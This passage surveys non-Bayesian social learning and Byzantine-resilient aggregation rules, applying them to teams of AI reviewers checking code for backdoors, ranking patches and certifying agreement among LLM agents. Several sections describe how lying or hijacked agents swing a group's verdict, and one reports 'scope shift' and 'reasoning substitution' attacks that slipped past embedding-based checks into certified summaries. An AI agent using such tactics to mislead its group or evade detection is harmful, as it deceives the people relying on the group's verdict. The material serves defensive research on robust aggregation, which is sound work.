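Economists study such groups under the name "non-Bayesian social learning". The agents apply Bayes' rule to their own observations but use a simpler formula for their neighbours' beliefs. A fully Bayesian agent would avoid counting the same evidence twice, but the calculations are impractical in all but the simplest networks.

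The usual model has a fixed list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. In each round, every agent makes a private observation and knows how probable that observation would be under each hypothesis. Agents send one another their beliefs, meaning the probabilities they give to the hypotheses, but not their observations.

### Averaging beliefs after each observation

Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, analyse the rule

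b_i(t+1) = W_ii BU_i( b_i(t) ) + Σ_j W_ij b_j(t)

Here b_i(t) is agent i's list of probabilities at round t, and BU_i is that list after agent i applies Bayes' rule to its newest observation. The sum runs over agent i's neighbours, and the weights add up to 1. If no new observations arrive, this is the DeGroot model.

Suppose two reviewers are deciding whether some code contains a backdoor, and it does. Reviewer A runs one random test per round, which raises an alarm with probability 0.6 if there is a backdoor and 0.2 if there isn't. Reviewer B reads the documentation, which looks the same either way. Both start by assigning probability 0.5 to a backdoor, and each gives half its weight to the other's belief.

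- **Round 1.** A's test raises an alarm, which is three times as likely with a backdoor as without one. Bayes' rule takes A from 0.5 to 0.75, and averaging with B's 0.5 gives 0.625. B stays at 0.5.
- **Round 2.** A gets another alarm. Bayes' rule takes it from 0.625 to 0.833, and averaging with B's 0.5 gives 0.667. B averages its own 0.5 with A's 0.625 and moves to 0.563.

A would have reached 0.9 by now on its own, so listening to B has slowed it down. But B could never have learned anything alone and is now moving towards the truth.

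Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every agent's belief in the true hypothesis converges to 1 if four conditions hold:

- the network is strongly connected;
- every agent gives some weight to its own evidence;
- at least one agent starts with a belief above zero in the truth;
- for each false hypothesis, at least one agent's observations would follow a different pattern than they do under the truth.

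Influence matters much less here than in Golub and Jackson's model. A group of any size can learn the truth, even if its least informed members are the most influential. An agent cannot go on believing a hypothesis that predicts its own observations badly. Its belief in that hypothesis can reach zero only if its neighbours' beliefs do too, so its evidence eventually affects everyone's beliefs.

The theorem assumes that everyone reports truthfully, and a single member that ignores all other reports violates the first condition. In an example from the same paper, one agent has conclusive evidence, while the other has none and ignores its neighbour. If the informed agent gives 10% of its weight to the other agent, whose belief stays at 0.5, the informed agent's belief in the false hypothesis never falls below 5%. It would know the truth after one observation if it ignored its neighbour.

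A liar can do worse when the evidence is weaker. Suppose reviewer A's only neighbour always reports a belief of 0 in the backdoor. If A gives this neighbour a weight of α, each round multiplies A's belief in the backdoor by 1 − α, and A's tests have to make up the loss. The average amount that one test adds to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth is

K = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.38

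This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how well an agent can tell the truth from a particular false hypothesis. In this example, if α is below about 32%, the evidence keeps A's belief in the backdoor from falling to zero, although that belief can never exceed 1 − α. Above that threshold, the belief falls to zero however many tests A runs. New evidence therefore gives some protection against a stubborn liar, unlike repeated averaging alone.

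### Averaging logarithms instead

In linear pooling, an agent averages the probabilities themselves. In logarithmic pooling, it averages their logarithms, converts the results back and rescales them to add up to 1. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to its new observation. In *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2015) support logarithmic pooling by showing that agents will use it if they are rational in every respect except that they treat a neighbour's current belief as a complete summary of what that neighbour knows.

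The drawback is that one very low report can outweigh many high ones. Suppose four reviewers give the backdoor a probability of 0.9, and a fifth gives a lower figure. With equal weights, the pooled belief is:

| Fifth report | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| One in a million | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| One in a billion | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

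The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the fifth reviewer can bring the result as close to zero as it likes. A report of exactly zero is a permanent veto, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a belief of zero. Linear pooling has no such veto, so it's enough for one agent to start with some belief in the truth.

### Trimming the log-odds

Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, adapt logarithmic pooling to tolerate up to F Byzantine agents in the whole network. In one of their two rules, each agent lists the logarithms of its beliefs in the m hypotheses. The agent considers every set of (m + 1)F + 1 lists drawn from its own and its neighbours'. By Tverberg's theorem, each set can be split into F + 1 groups whose convex hulls share a point. At least one group contains only honest lists, so the shared point lies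 within the convex hull of the honest lists. The agent then averages these points with its own list.

This is very slow to compute. With ten hypotheses and F = 2, each set contains 23 lists, and an agent with 30 lists would have to process about two million sets in every round.

Su and Vaidya's pairwise rule avoids this by comparing two hypotheses at a time. For each pair, an honest agent does the following in every round:

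1. It sends its neighbours its current log-odds, the logarithm of how much likelier it thinks one hypothesis is than the other.
2. It sorts the log-odds it receives and discards the F highest and F lowest.
3. It averages the rest with its own.
4. It adds the log-odds supported by all the private evidence it has collected since the start.

The last step is unusual because an agent counts its first observation again in every round, whereas ordinary logarithmic pooling adds only the newest observation. Suppose an agent with no neighbours sees one alarm in the first round and nothing informative afterwards. After ten rounds, it would put the odds of a backdoor at 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1, although the alarm justifies only 3 to 1. The rule can identify the true hypothesis, but its output can't be used as a probability.

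The repeated counting also explains why beliefs in false hypotheses fall so quickly. For groups without liars, Su and Vaidya prove that these beliefs eventually fall as fast as exp(−Ct²), where C is a constant, while other rules achieve only exp(−Rt) for some rate R. Their convergence proof implies that the exponent also grows as t² in the long run when there are liars, but it doesn't bound how long this takes. Their bound for groups without liars is very loose. For seven agents and 95% confidence, it guarantees the rate only after more than 800 billion rounds.

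Trimming may remove honest reports, so the rule also requires evidence to be widely spread. Su and Vaidya consider every network that could remain after removing the liars and up to F more incoming links for each honest agent. Each such network must have exactly one group whose members can all reach one another and receive nothing from outside. That group may determine everyone's beliefs, so its members' combined evidence must distinguish the true hypothesis from every false one. Su and Vaidya argue that no consensus-based rule can work under a weaker condition.

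In a complete network of seven reviewers with F = 2, any three honest reviewers could form this group. At least three of the five honest reviewers must therefore be able to detect a backdoor from their own observations. Since the two liars could be among those with this ability, at least five of the seven need it.

### Taking the lowest belief

*A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) replaces averaging with a minimum rule. Each agent keeps a private belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule using only its own observations, and a shared belief, which it sends to its neighbours. To update its shared belief, the agent takes the lowest of its private belief, its last shared belief and its neighbours' shared beliefs for each hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

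The agents are in effect ruling out hypotheses together. Suppose the code is safe, has a backdoor in a library, or has one in the build script. Reviewer A has nearly ruled out the library and gives the three hypotheses 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Reviewer B has nearly ruled out the build script and gives them 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Taking the lowest value for each hypothesis gives 0.49, 0.02 and 0.02, which rescale to a belief of 0.92 that the code is safe. Logarithmic pooling would give 0.71, and linear pooling 0.49.

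Mitra and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a few unlucky observations do not start a downward spiral in everyone's belief in the truth. The rescaling never lowers a belief, so a new shared belief in the truth can't be lower than the lowest private or shared belief that went into it. The private beliefs in the truth also stay above some positive level.

With the minimum rule, every agent rejects a false hypothesis at a long-run rate of at least the largest K in the network. Under logarithmic pooling, the rate is the average of the agents' K values, weighted by influence, and under linear pooling it is at most that average. In one simulation by Mitra and colleagues, only one of five agents had informative observations, with K = 0.087. At the theoretical rates, cutting the belief in the false hypothesis by a factor of 1,000 takes about 80 rounds with the minimum rule and 400 with logarithmic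 pooling. Adding five uninformed agents doubles the time for logarithmic pooling to 800 rounds but doesn't change the time for the minimum rule.

The advantage disappears if every agent is equally well informed, because then the average K equals the largest K. Neither rule adds up the agents' evidence. A central aggregator that received seven equally informative, independent streams of observations could reject a false hypothesis seven times as fast.

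Long-run rates are also an incomplete measure of speed. In *Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Social Learning in Finite Time*, Sundaram and Mitra (2020) point out that under any rule that lets agents eventually learn the truth, an agent that names the hypothesis it currently thinks most likely will be right from some round onwards, although it doesn't know when it has reached that round. The paper also gives an algorithm in which agents send only a yes or no for each hypothesis.

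### Protecting the minimum from liars

Under the minimum rule, any liar can permanently eliminate the true hypothesis by reporting zero belief in it once. In the Byzantine version, each agent therefore discards the F highest and F lowest of its neighbours' beliefs in each hypothesis, then takes the minimum of the remaining beliefs and its own private belief. An agent with fewer than 2F + 1 neighbours ignores them and uses only its own evidence.

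As in W-MSR, if at most F neighbours are Byzantine, the filter keeps only beliefs within the honest range. It may also discard the lowest honest beliefs, which can come from the best-informed agents. The proved lower bound on the rate is therefore the smallest K among the honest agents that can tell the false hypothesis from the truth, instead of the largest.

Mitra and colleagues tested this version on nine agents with three hypotheses and one adversary. From round 20, the adversary reported a belief of 0.1 in the true hypothesis and 0.45 in each false one. Even this modest lie made both linear and logarithmic pooling fail, while agents using the trimmed minimum rule still identified the true hypothesis. The adversary kept repeating the same report, so the experiment did not test the rules against a strategic liar.

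### Why 2F + 1 agents need evidence

Suppose F = 2 and a reviewer cannot detect backdoors itself, but four of its neighbours can. Two become confident that the code is safe and two that it has a backdoor. Either pair could be lying, and the reviewer would receive the same messages in both cases. Other uninformed agents cannot help it decide, because they can only pass on what they have heard. With a fifth informed neighbour, at least three of the five must be honest.

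For each pair of hypotheses, the theorem for the trimmed minimum rule requires that either every agent or at least 2F + 1 agents can tell the two apart. Different pairs can rely on different agents. The network must also carry the evidence to the other agents, so in any group of agents that all lack evidence about a pair, at least one member must have at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside the group.

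Unlike r-robustness, this condition is easy to check. Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach for Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Extensions to Byzantine-Resilience*, describe a procedure that first marks every agent that can tell the pair apart, then repeatedly marks any agent with at least 2F + 1 marked neighbours until no more qualify. The network meets the condition if the procedure marks every agent for every pair.

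| Rule | What the network needs | Who must be able to tell each pair apart | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | Strong connection | At least one agent | At most the influence-weighted average K |
| Logarithmic pooling | Strong connection | At least one agent | The influence-weighted average K |
| Minimum | Strong connection | At least one agent | At least the largest K |
| Trimmed log-odds | One source group after any allowed removal of links | At least one agent in every possible source group | Log-odds grow with t² |
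| Trimmed minimum | 2F + 1 outside neighbours for a member of every uninformed group | At least 2F + 1 agents, unless all can | At least the smallest K among informed honest agents |

These requirements are hard for a small team to meet. If only one of seven reviewers can find the backdoor, neither trimmed rule guarantees that the group will learn of it, even with F = 1. This is partly because the agents exchange only beliefs. If the reviewer could show the others the malicious line and let them check it, it would not need four more reviewers to support its claim.

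### Mixing rules, and the price of speed

In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) place linear and logarithmic pooling in one family with harmonic pooling, which averages the reciprocals of the beliefs. They prove that all agents still learn the truth if agents use different rules from this family and switch between them on a schedule fixed in advance. The weight agents give their neighbours may also decrease over time, as long as it falls more slowly than 1/t.

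The pooling rule affects how fast agents learn. If agents gradually give less weight to one another's beliefs, harmonic pooling lets everyone learn at least as fast as the best-informed member. With linear pooling, nobody learns faster than the least informed member, and one member with no relevant evidence can slow the whole group's learning to below an exponential rate. In a simulated committee of engineers, economists and managers, switching everyone to harmonic pooling after ten rounds sped up learning without any extra evidence.

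Oukaci and colleagues do not model adversaries, and the pooling rules that produce the fastest learning also make it easiest for one agent to veto a hypothesis. In the earlier example, where four reviewers report 0.9 and a fifth reports one in a million, harmonic pooling gives about 0.00004, compared with 0.27 for logarithmic pooling and 0.72 for linear pooling. The rules that speed up learning give more weight to whoever most doubts a hypothesis, which helps if that agent has found good evidence against it but not if the agent is lying.

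### Do AI agents meet the assumptions?

All of these results require a steady supply of fresh evidence. An AI reviewer gets fresh evidence when it runs a new test or opens another file, but not when it rereads the same file, even if its wording changes each time. If it treats ten readings of an ambiguous line as ten separate observations, it will become far too confident.

Independence between agents is not always necessary. Jadbabaie et al. and Mitra et al. allow different agents' observations in the same round to be correlated. Oukaci et al. assume independence for their main theorem, but they call the assumption very unrealistic and believe the theorem would hold without it. Agents built on the same model raise a harder problem, because they may all misread their evidence in the same way.

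The only useful evidence can also lie in the correlation between agents' observations. Jadbabaie and colleagues describe two agents that each see heads or tails with equal probability. Under one hypothesis their results always match, and under the other they always differ. Neither agent can learn anything from its own results, so exchanging beliefs doesn't help, but anyone who saw both results would know the answer. Two code reviewers would have a similar problem if one had a checksum of the approved program, the other had a checksum of the installed one, and they exchanged only their estimates of how likely the code was to be safe.

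The assumption of known likelihoods is probably the hardest to meet, because a language model has to estimate how often a given test raises an alarm in safe and in compromised code. Suppose reviewer A still believes that a backdoor triggers alarms 60% of the time, but the one in this code is well hidden and triggers them only 30% of the time. Each test then lowers A's log-odds of a backdoor by 0.16 on average, so more testing makes A more confident that the code is safe. Under the untrimmed minimum rule, A would mislead the whole group. Trimming can protect the others only if there are at most F liars and misinformed agents in total.

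The true hypothesis must also be on the list from the start. If the reviewers consider only a backdoor in the library or the build script, they cannot discover that the fault is in the compiler. Su and Vaidya note that, in groups without liars, a version of their rule can find the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence even if none is exactly true. Mitra and colleagues say that their minimum rule cannot in general handle this case. AI agents that exchange written messages could propose a new hypothesis midway, but none of these rules includes a step for adding one.

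## Rankings, verdicts and written answers

Reviewers may rank several patches, give linked yes-or-no verdicts, or write an explanation instead of reporting a number. Agents can still gossip about such judgments if they first convert them into numbers, but the method of conversion affects both the result and what a liar can achieve.

### Gossiping about rankings

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, by Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, describes a method with three steps:

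1. Each agent turns its ranking into a list of numbers.
2. The agents gossip in pairs, and both partners adopt the midpoint of their two lists.
3. After enough meetings, each agent turns its list into scores and sorts the options by score.

The numbers depend on the voting rule. Under the Borda rule, the list contains each option's rank, and the option with the lowest average rank comes first.

Suppose five agents rank three patches for a security hole. Four of them choose the order A, B, C, and the fifth chooses B, C, A. The ranks of A, B and C are then (1, 2, 3) for each of the four and (3, 1, 2) for the fifth. If the fifth agent meets one of the others and they average their lists, both end up with (2, 1.5, 2.5). These numbers are no longer ranks, but sorting them still gives a ranking, with B first. With more meetings, all five lists approach (1.4, 1.8, 2.8), which gives every agent the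 order A, B, C.

Now suppose an outsider hijacks one of the four agents that favoured A and makes it submit B, C, A:

| | A's average rank | B's average rank | C's average rank | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | A, B, C |
| One dishonest ranking | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | B, A, C |

The group now chooses B, although three of the five submitted rankings still place A above B. The liar achieved this by putting A last. If it had submitted B, A, C instead, A and B would have tied.

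The Copeland rule ignores how far apart two options are in a ranking. Each agent's list has one entry for every pair of options, which is 1 if the agent prefers the first option and 0 if it prefers the second. Averaging these entries gives the share of agents that prefer the first option in each pair. An option scores +1 for every option it beats by a majority and −1 for every option it loses to. Despite the dishonest ranking, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so the scores are 2, 0 and −2 and the consensus is still A, B, C. Changing it would take a second dishonest ranking. The drawback is that agents send longer messages than under Borda, with 45 numbers instead of 10 when there are ten options.

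Copeland can also produce ties. If three agents submit the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Every option scores 0, and a fixed tie-breaking rule decides the order.

### When the ranking stops changing

Agents can find the right ranking once they are close enough to the average that the remaining error can't change the order. Le Caillec and colleagues call the permitted distance from the average the stability radius, r. Under Borda, r is the smallest gap between two average ranks, divided by √2, because the shortest way to close a gap is to move both ranks by half of it. In the honest example, r is 0.4/√2, or 0.28. Under Copeland, r depends on the closest pairwise majority, which is 80% here, so r is 0.3.

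For N agents and n options, the expected number of pairs that an average agent has in the wrong order after t meetings is at most

[n(n − 1)/2] × γ/(N r²) × e^(−λt/2)

Here γ is the sum of the squared distances between the agents' starting lists and the average list, and λ is twice the spectral gap. The proof uses the facts that ordinary gossip shrinks the agents' squared distances from the average exponentially and that an agent can have the wrong order only if its distance exceeds r. For the five honest agents under Borda in a complete network, the bound is 36e^(−t/4), which falls below 0.01 after 33 meetings.

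Gossip therefore takes longer to settle a close contest, and it also takes longer in a poorly connected network. In a test with 250 agents and seven options, Borda gossip took about 8,060 meetings on a grid and 1,880 on a network with some random long-distance links. Copeland gossip took 6,794 and 1,677, so the network mattered much more than the voting rule.

### How many dishonest rankings change the result

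The stability radius also gives a guarantee against liars. If a share ε of the agents replace their rankings, the average list can move by at most 2ε times the length of the longest possible list, so the consensus does not change as long as ε is below r divided by twice that length. In the honest example, the limit is 3.8% under Borda and 8.7% under Copeland, which is too low to cover even one agent in five. The guarantee is very cautious, since it takes one dishonest ranking to change the Borda result and two to change the Copeland result.

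Le Caillec and colleagues also measured the breakdown point in simulations. They drew honest rankings from the Mallows model, in which there is a true order and each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a factor φ. The liars submitted the true order reversed. With seven options and φ = 0.6, the smallest share of liars that changed the consensus in at least one of 1,000 trials was:

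| Agents | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 250 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 12% | 12% |

The 1% figure is the lowest share tested. Larger groups do better because the honest agents' random errors cancel out. In the Mallows model, an honest agent puts two neighbouring options in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is 62.5% here. However large the group, liars with reversed rankings can overturn such a majority once they exceed (1 − φ)/2 of the group, or 20%. If φ is 0.9, they need only 5%. The breakdown point for rankings therefore depends on how much honest agents agree, unlike the one-half and one-third limits for single numbers.

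Copeland was more accurate than Borda when some rankings were random. In a centralised test with 100 agents and eight options, 30 of the rankings were random. On average, Borda put 0.25 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, and Copeland 0.07. The Kemeny ranking, which minimises the total number of pairwise disagreements with the submitted rankings, was about as accurate as Copeland, at 0.06. The Kemeny ranking is hard to compute in general, but agents can approximate it by starting from any consensus ranking and swapping adjacent options whenever a majority prefers the opposite order. In the patch example, this would put A back ahead of B.

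The main weakness of the robustness analysis is that it assumes the liars average honestly after submitting a false ranking. Under Borda, the final conversion into a ranking only sorts the averages, so an agent that sent 1,000 as A's rank would put A last for everyone, although Le Caillec and colleagues suggest that the conversion limits the effect of impossible values. Receivers could reject lists that no set of rankings could produce, but a stubborn agent doesn't need impossible values. If the hijacked agent keeps sending (3, 1, 2) and never updates, the honest agents' expected average puts B ahead of A after three meetings, and Copeland withstands this for only eight.

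The researchers tested stubborn liars and found results similar to those with liars that average. However, the test had only 3,000 agents and at most 20,000 meetings, or about 13 per agent. In a longer run, the stubborn agents would determine the whole result, as they do under any plain averaging.

### When majorities contradict one another

For a single yes-or-no question, agents can average ones and zeros and check whether the result is above one-half. Linked questions are harder, as List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show with an example from legal scholarship. Three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and not otherwise:

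| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent even though each judge is consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. In another, starker example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that the loss is bearable, yet all three reject the proposal because each disputes a different point.

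Changing the voting threshold doesn't help. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike, decide every proposition by the same rule, and always give a complete and consistent result. In the court example, "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "these were not both the case" each have two supporters out of three. A procedure that treats members and propositions alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three, and either result is a contradiction.

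Groups therefore have to give up one of these requirements. They usually stop treating all propositions alike and vote either on the premises, from which they derive the conclusion, or only on the conclusion. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes that the premise-based procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent result if the group sets it up suitably.

The choice also affects accuracy. Suppose seven reviewers will run some code only if both its library and its build script are safe, and each reviewer judges each part correctly with probability 0.7, independently of everything else. The chance of a correct decision is:

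| | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts are safe | 76% | 48% |
| One part is unsafe | 89% | 96% |

Voting on the conclusion is more cautious than voting on each premise, because a reviewer votes to run the code only if they accept both premises. Under the premise-based procedure, a reviewer who accepts only one premise still adds a vote for it. That procedure therefore makes it easier for liars to get the code run and harder for them to block it.

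### Gossip about different premises

In a peer-to-peer network, different agents can discuss different parts of the question. Suppose 300 reviewers divide in the same proportions as the three judges. If they gossip about the library and the script separately, everyone learns that two-thirds consider each part safe, and they run the code. If they gossip about the conclusion, everyone learns that only one-third would run it, and they refuse. Two parts of the network could therefore reach opposite decisions at the same time, even though nobody lied and both calculated their averages correctly.

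A single agent that adopts its neighbours' majority view on each question can contradict itself in the same way. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) models peers with logically connected beliefs and draws this parallel between voting and belief updating.

The averages for separate questions don't show whether the same agents accept both premises. Agents can keep this information by gossiping about combinations of verdicts. Here they would learn that one-third accept both premises, one-third accept only the one about the library and one-third accept only the one about the script. They must also agree in advance how to turn these shares into a decision.

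The order of the questions can matter too. If the reviewers first decide not to run the code and then decide that the library is safe, to stay consistent they must conclude that the script is unsafe, although two-thirds of them think it is safe. An adversary that controls the order of discussion could therefore choose which majority the group overrules.

Splitting the work between teams also makes it easier for liars to gain a majority in one of them. If four of seven reviewers check the library and three check the script, two liars in the smaller team control its verdict. They make up less than a third of all the reviewers, so a limit on liars in the whole group doesn't protect each team.

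### Comparing written answers

With written answers, agents must first decide what counts as agreement. Consider three replies about the same code:

- "Don't run it. The library opens a network port."
- "Unsafe, because a dependency accepts outside connections."
- "Don't run it. The tests fail."

The three replies all differ under an exact comparison, but they count as one answer if only their final verdicts are compared. A comparison of meaning should group the first two and separate the third.

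**Matching final answers** works well if the task has a short answer, such as a number or a verdict. The most common answer can then serve as the "middle" one. But two agents count as agreeing even if their reasons conflict.

**Embeddings** are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The angle between two lists measures how different the texts are. Agents could average embeddings by gossip, as they do other numbers, but the average usually doesn't correspond to any actual text. A group can instead choose the submitted answer whose embedding has the smallest total distance to the others.

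**A judging model** can decide whether two answers are equivalent. It can capture distinctions that the other methods miss, but its verdicts may not sort the answers into clear groups. For example, it might match the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. The agents must also trust the judge, as they must trust any evaluator that scores answers.

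### What a certificate of agreement guarantees

In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) built a protocol to certify that agents agree in meaning as well as in their verdicts. All honest agents first receive the same set of answers through a reliable broadcast, so it isn't a gossip protocol. In the main tests, ten agents, two of them Byzantine, checked claims about climate change. Each answer contained a verdict ("support", "refute" or "insufficient evidence"), references to evidence and a written rationale.

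The protocol selects the most common verdict, which needs at least five supporters. It then searches those supporters' answers for a core of at least five with similar embeddings. If it finds one, the agents sign a certificate that covers the verdict and a numerical summary of the core. Otherwise, they can certify the verdict alone or abort.

The researchers found that two lying agents had changed the verdict in one test round. Five honest agents chose "insufficient evidence" and three chose "support". Both liars also chose "support", which produced a tie, and the published tie-breaking rule favoured "support". The five answers for "support" were similar enough to form a core, so the protocol issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's verdict.

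Requiring a lead of at least one vote prevents this attack and reduces the share of rounds with a certificate from 90% to 88%. To guarantee that the certified verdict is the most common one among honest agents, the lead must be larger than the number of liars, which here means three votes. The share then falls to 72%, or 64% if the liars see the honest answers before they reply.

The embeddings add nothing to this guarantee. The core must contain at least seven of the ten answers for its size alone to guarantee that most honest agents hold the certified verdict. At most three agents can then support another verdict, so the certified verdict already leads by at least four votes. Xu and colleagues prove this in general. In 50 test tasks, the full protocol certified the same rounds as a simple vote count with the same guarantee.

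### Exploiting the measure

A liar can also support the honest verdict and corrupt only the reasoning. Xu and colleagues tested two such attacks. A "scope shift" quietly widens or narrows a claim, for example by changing its time span. A "reasoning substitution" replaces the argument with one the evidence doesn't support. Half of the attacks also imitated the honest agents' style.

The researchers then compared several ways of detecting these answers. The table shows the share of attacks caught when each method wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, with ranges covering the plain and imitating versions:

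| Measure | Scope shift | Reasoning substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 0–2% | 6–8% |
| Overlap with the group's common words | 38–40% | 68–80% |
| Overlap in cited evidence | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 10–30% | 40–50% |

The judge's results come from only ten tasks, while the others come from 50. The judge also rated how well the evidence supported each answer, so the experiment didn't test a model that judges equivalence.

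Embeddings did badly because honest agents' rationales differed from one another about as much as the attacks differed from them. The protocol allowed an angle of 0.65 radians from the centre, but a tenth of honest answers were more than 0.99 radians away. The median angle for each type of attack was between 0.58 and 0.85. A limit loose enough to keep most honest answers would therefore let in most attacks.

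In a smaller test with 40 attacks, 90% of the scope shifts that imitated honest style fell within the permitted angle, and all of them entered the certified core. Some reasoning substitutions outside the permitted angle also entered, because the software accepted chains of answers in which each answer was close to the next but not necessarily to the centre. All ten certified summaries included corrupted reasoning.

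Word overlap did better because it detects small changes in wording that embeddings tend to miss. It also gives every agent the same result, whereas embeddings can differ slightly between computers, and even these differences can stop honest agents from signing the same summary. But sentences with opposite meanings can contain the same words, as in "The patch fixes the library but breaks the script" and "The patch fixes the script but breaks the library." Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a liar could copy the group's vocabulary and reverse the meaning, but they did not test this attack.

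Close agreement between texts wasn't a sign of a correct verdict either. The tightness of the core was worse than chance at predicting whether the certified verdict matched the honest agents' most common one. The lead in votes was a moderately useful predictor.

Changing the format of the answers helped more than changing the protocol. In a test with eight tasks, the researchers replaced free-form rationales with answers of at most six words. The median distance of honest answers from their centre fell from 0.43 to 0.02 radians, while the median for attacks stayed near 0.7. Honest answers were then so alike that comparing the exact text would have worked about as well as using embeddings. However, the certificate no longer covered the agents' reasoning.

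## How language-model agents revise a judgment after hearing peers

The guarantees for averaging, clipping and filtering assume that honest agents apply a known formula to the reports they receive. A language model writes its answer freely, so it can report any number. Researchers have therefore tested whether the formulas describe how these models revise their answers, and whether the models become more accurate by hearing from one another.

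### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

In the DeGroot model, an agent's starting opinion has no lasting hold on it. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a permanent pull back towards that opinion:

x_i(t+1) = λ a_i(t) + (1 − λ) x_i(0)

Here a_i(t) is the weighted average of the opinions that agent i and its neighbours hold at round t, and λ is the agent's openness to influence, from 0 (its opinion never changes) to 1 (the DeGroot model). Suppose two agents start at 0.60 and 0.90, both have λ = 0.8, and each weights the two opinions equally. They settle close to each other, at 0.72 and 0.78, without reaching agreement.

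Under both models, every new opinion is an average of earlier ones, so no opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions.

Language models sometimes revise their opinions as the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models predict. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that groups of identical agents followed the DeGroot model almost perfectly. The Friedkin–Johnsen model also described most of the language models well, except Mistral Large, and the agents' average openness was above 0.8. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to ten rounds of discussion in networks that included an attacker. The model fit well but was less accurate at predicting later rounds from earlier ones. However, *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that language models' opinions change more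 sharply than the Friedkin–Johnsen model allows.

### Confidence that leaves the starting range

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, by Pokharel and Dantu, tests the formulas on discussions of questions that have a right answer. In each discussion, three copies of the same model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. The copies were arranged in a ring, and each received answers from one neighbour. In each of five rounds, an agent read its own last answer and its neighbour's, with a short explanation of each, and then listed the five diseases it considered most likely, with a probability for each. The study ran 90 discussions, using three models and ten cases, with three runs per case for each model.

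In one discussion of a COVID case, the agents' confidence in the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93. They had started with nearly identical opinions, so any form of averaging would have left them near 0.60. To explain such cases, Pokharel and Dantu propose that each agent has a hidden anchor, b_i, which pulls on its opinion in every round:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + α Σ_j ( x_j(t) − x_i(t) ) + β_i ( b_i − x_i(t) )

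The first pull is towards the neighbours and the second towards the anchor. If β_i is zero, this is the DeGroot model, and if the anchor is the agent's starting opinion, it is a form of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. But the anchor can lie outside the range of starting opinions. An agent at 0.60 whose neighbour is also at 0.60, with an anchor at 0.95 and β_i = 0.34, would move to 0.72 in one round.

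The hidden-anchor rule has more adjustable parameters than the other two, so it fits the data it is fitted to better. As a fairer test, the researchers fitted each rule to some runs of a case and used it to predict the round-by-round changes in another run of the same case. The first three columns of figures show the share of the variation in those changes that each rule explained. A negative figure means the rule did worse than predicting the average change.

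| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Runs that left the starting range by more than 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 27% |

The anchor rule was clearly the best predictor of Llama's revisions, and averaging was clearly the best predictor of gpt-oss's. Pokharel and Dantu conclude that gpt-oss essentially averages, but this seems too strong, since the DeGroot averaging model explained only 13% of the variation. No rule predicted Qwen's revisions well.

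It is also unclear what the anchors are. The researchers inferred them from the agents' answers and did not look for them inside the models. Depending on the model, the data for 46% to 87% of the agents were compatible with having no anchor.

Opinions may also leave the starting range because agents combine different evidence. If two doctors examine different evidence and each arrives at 0.60, together they have reason to go above 0.60. Logarithmic pooling with Bayesian updates allows for this, while plain averaging doesn't. In this experiment, however, the agents were copies of one model reading the same symptoms, so a neighbour's agreement provided little new evidence. Accuracy didn't rise with confidence either. Llama, whose confidence moved most, ended on the correct disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two.

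### What a filter can guarantee

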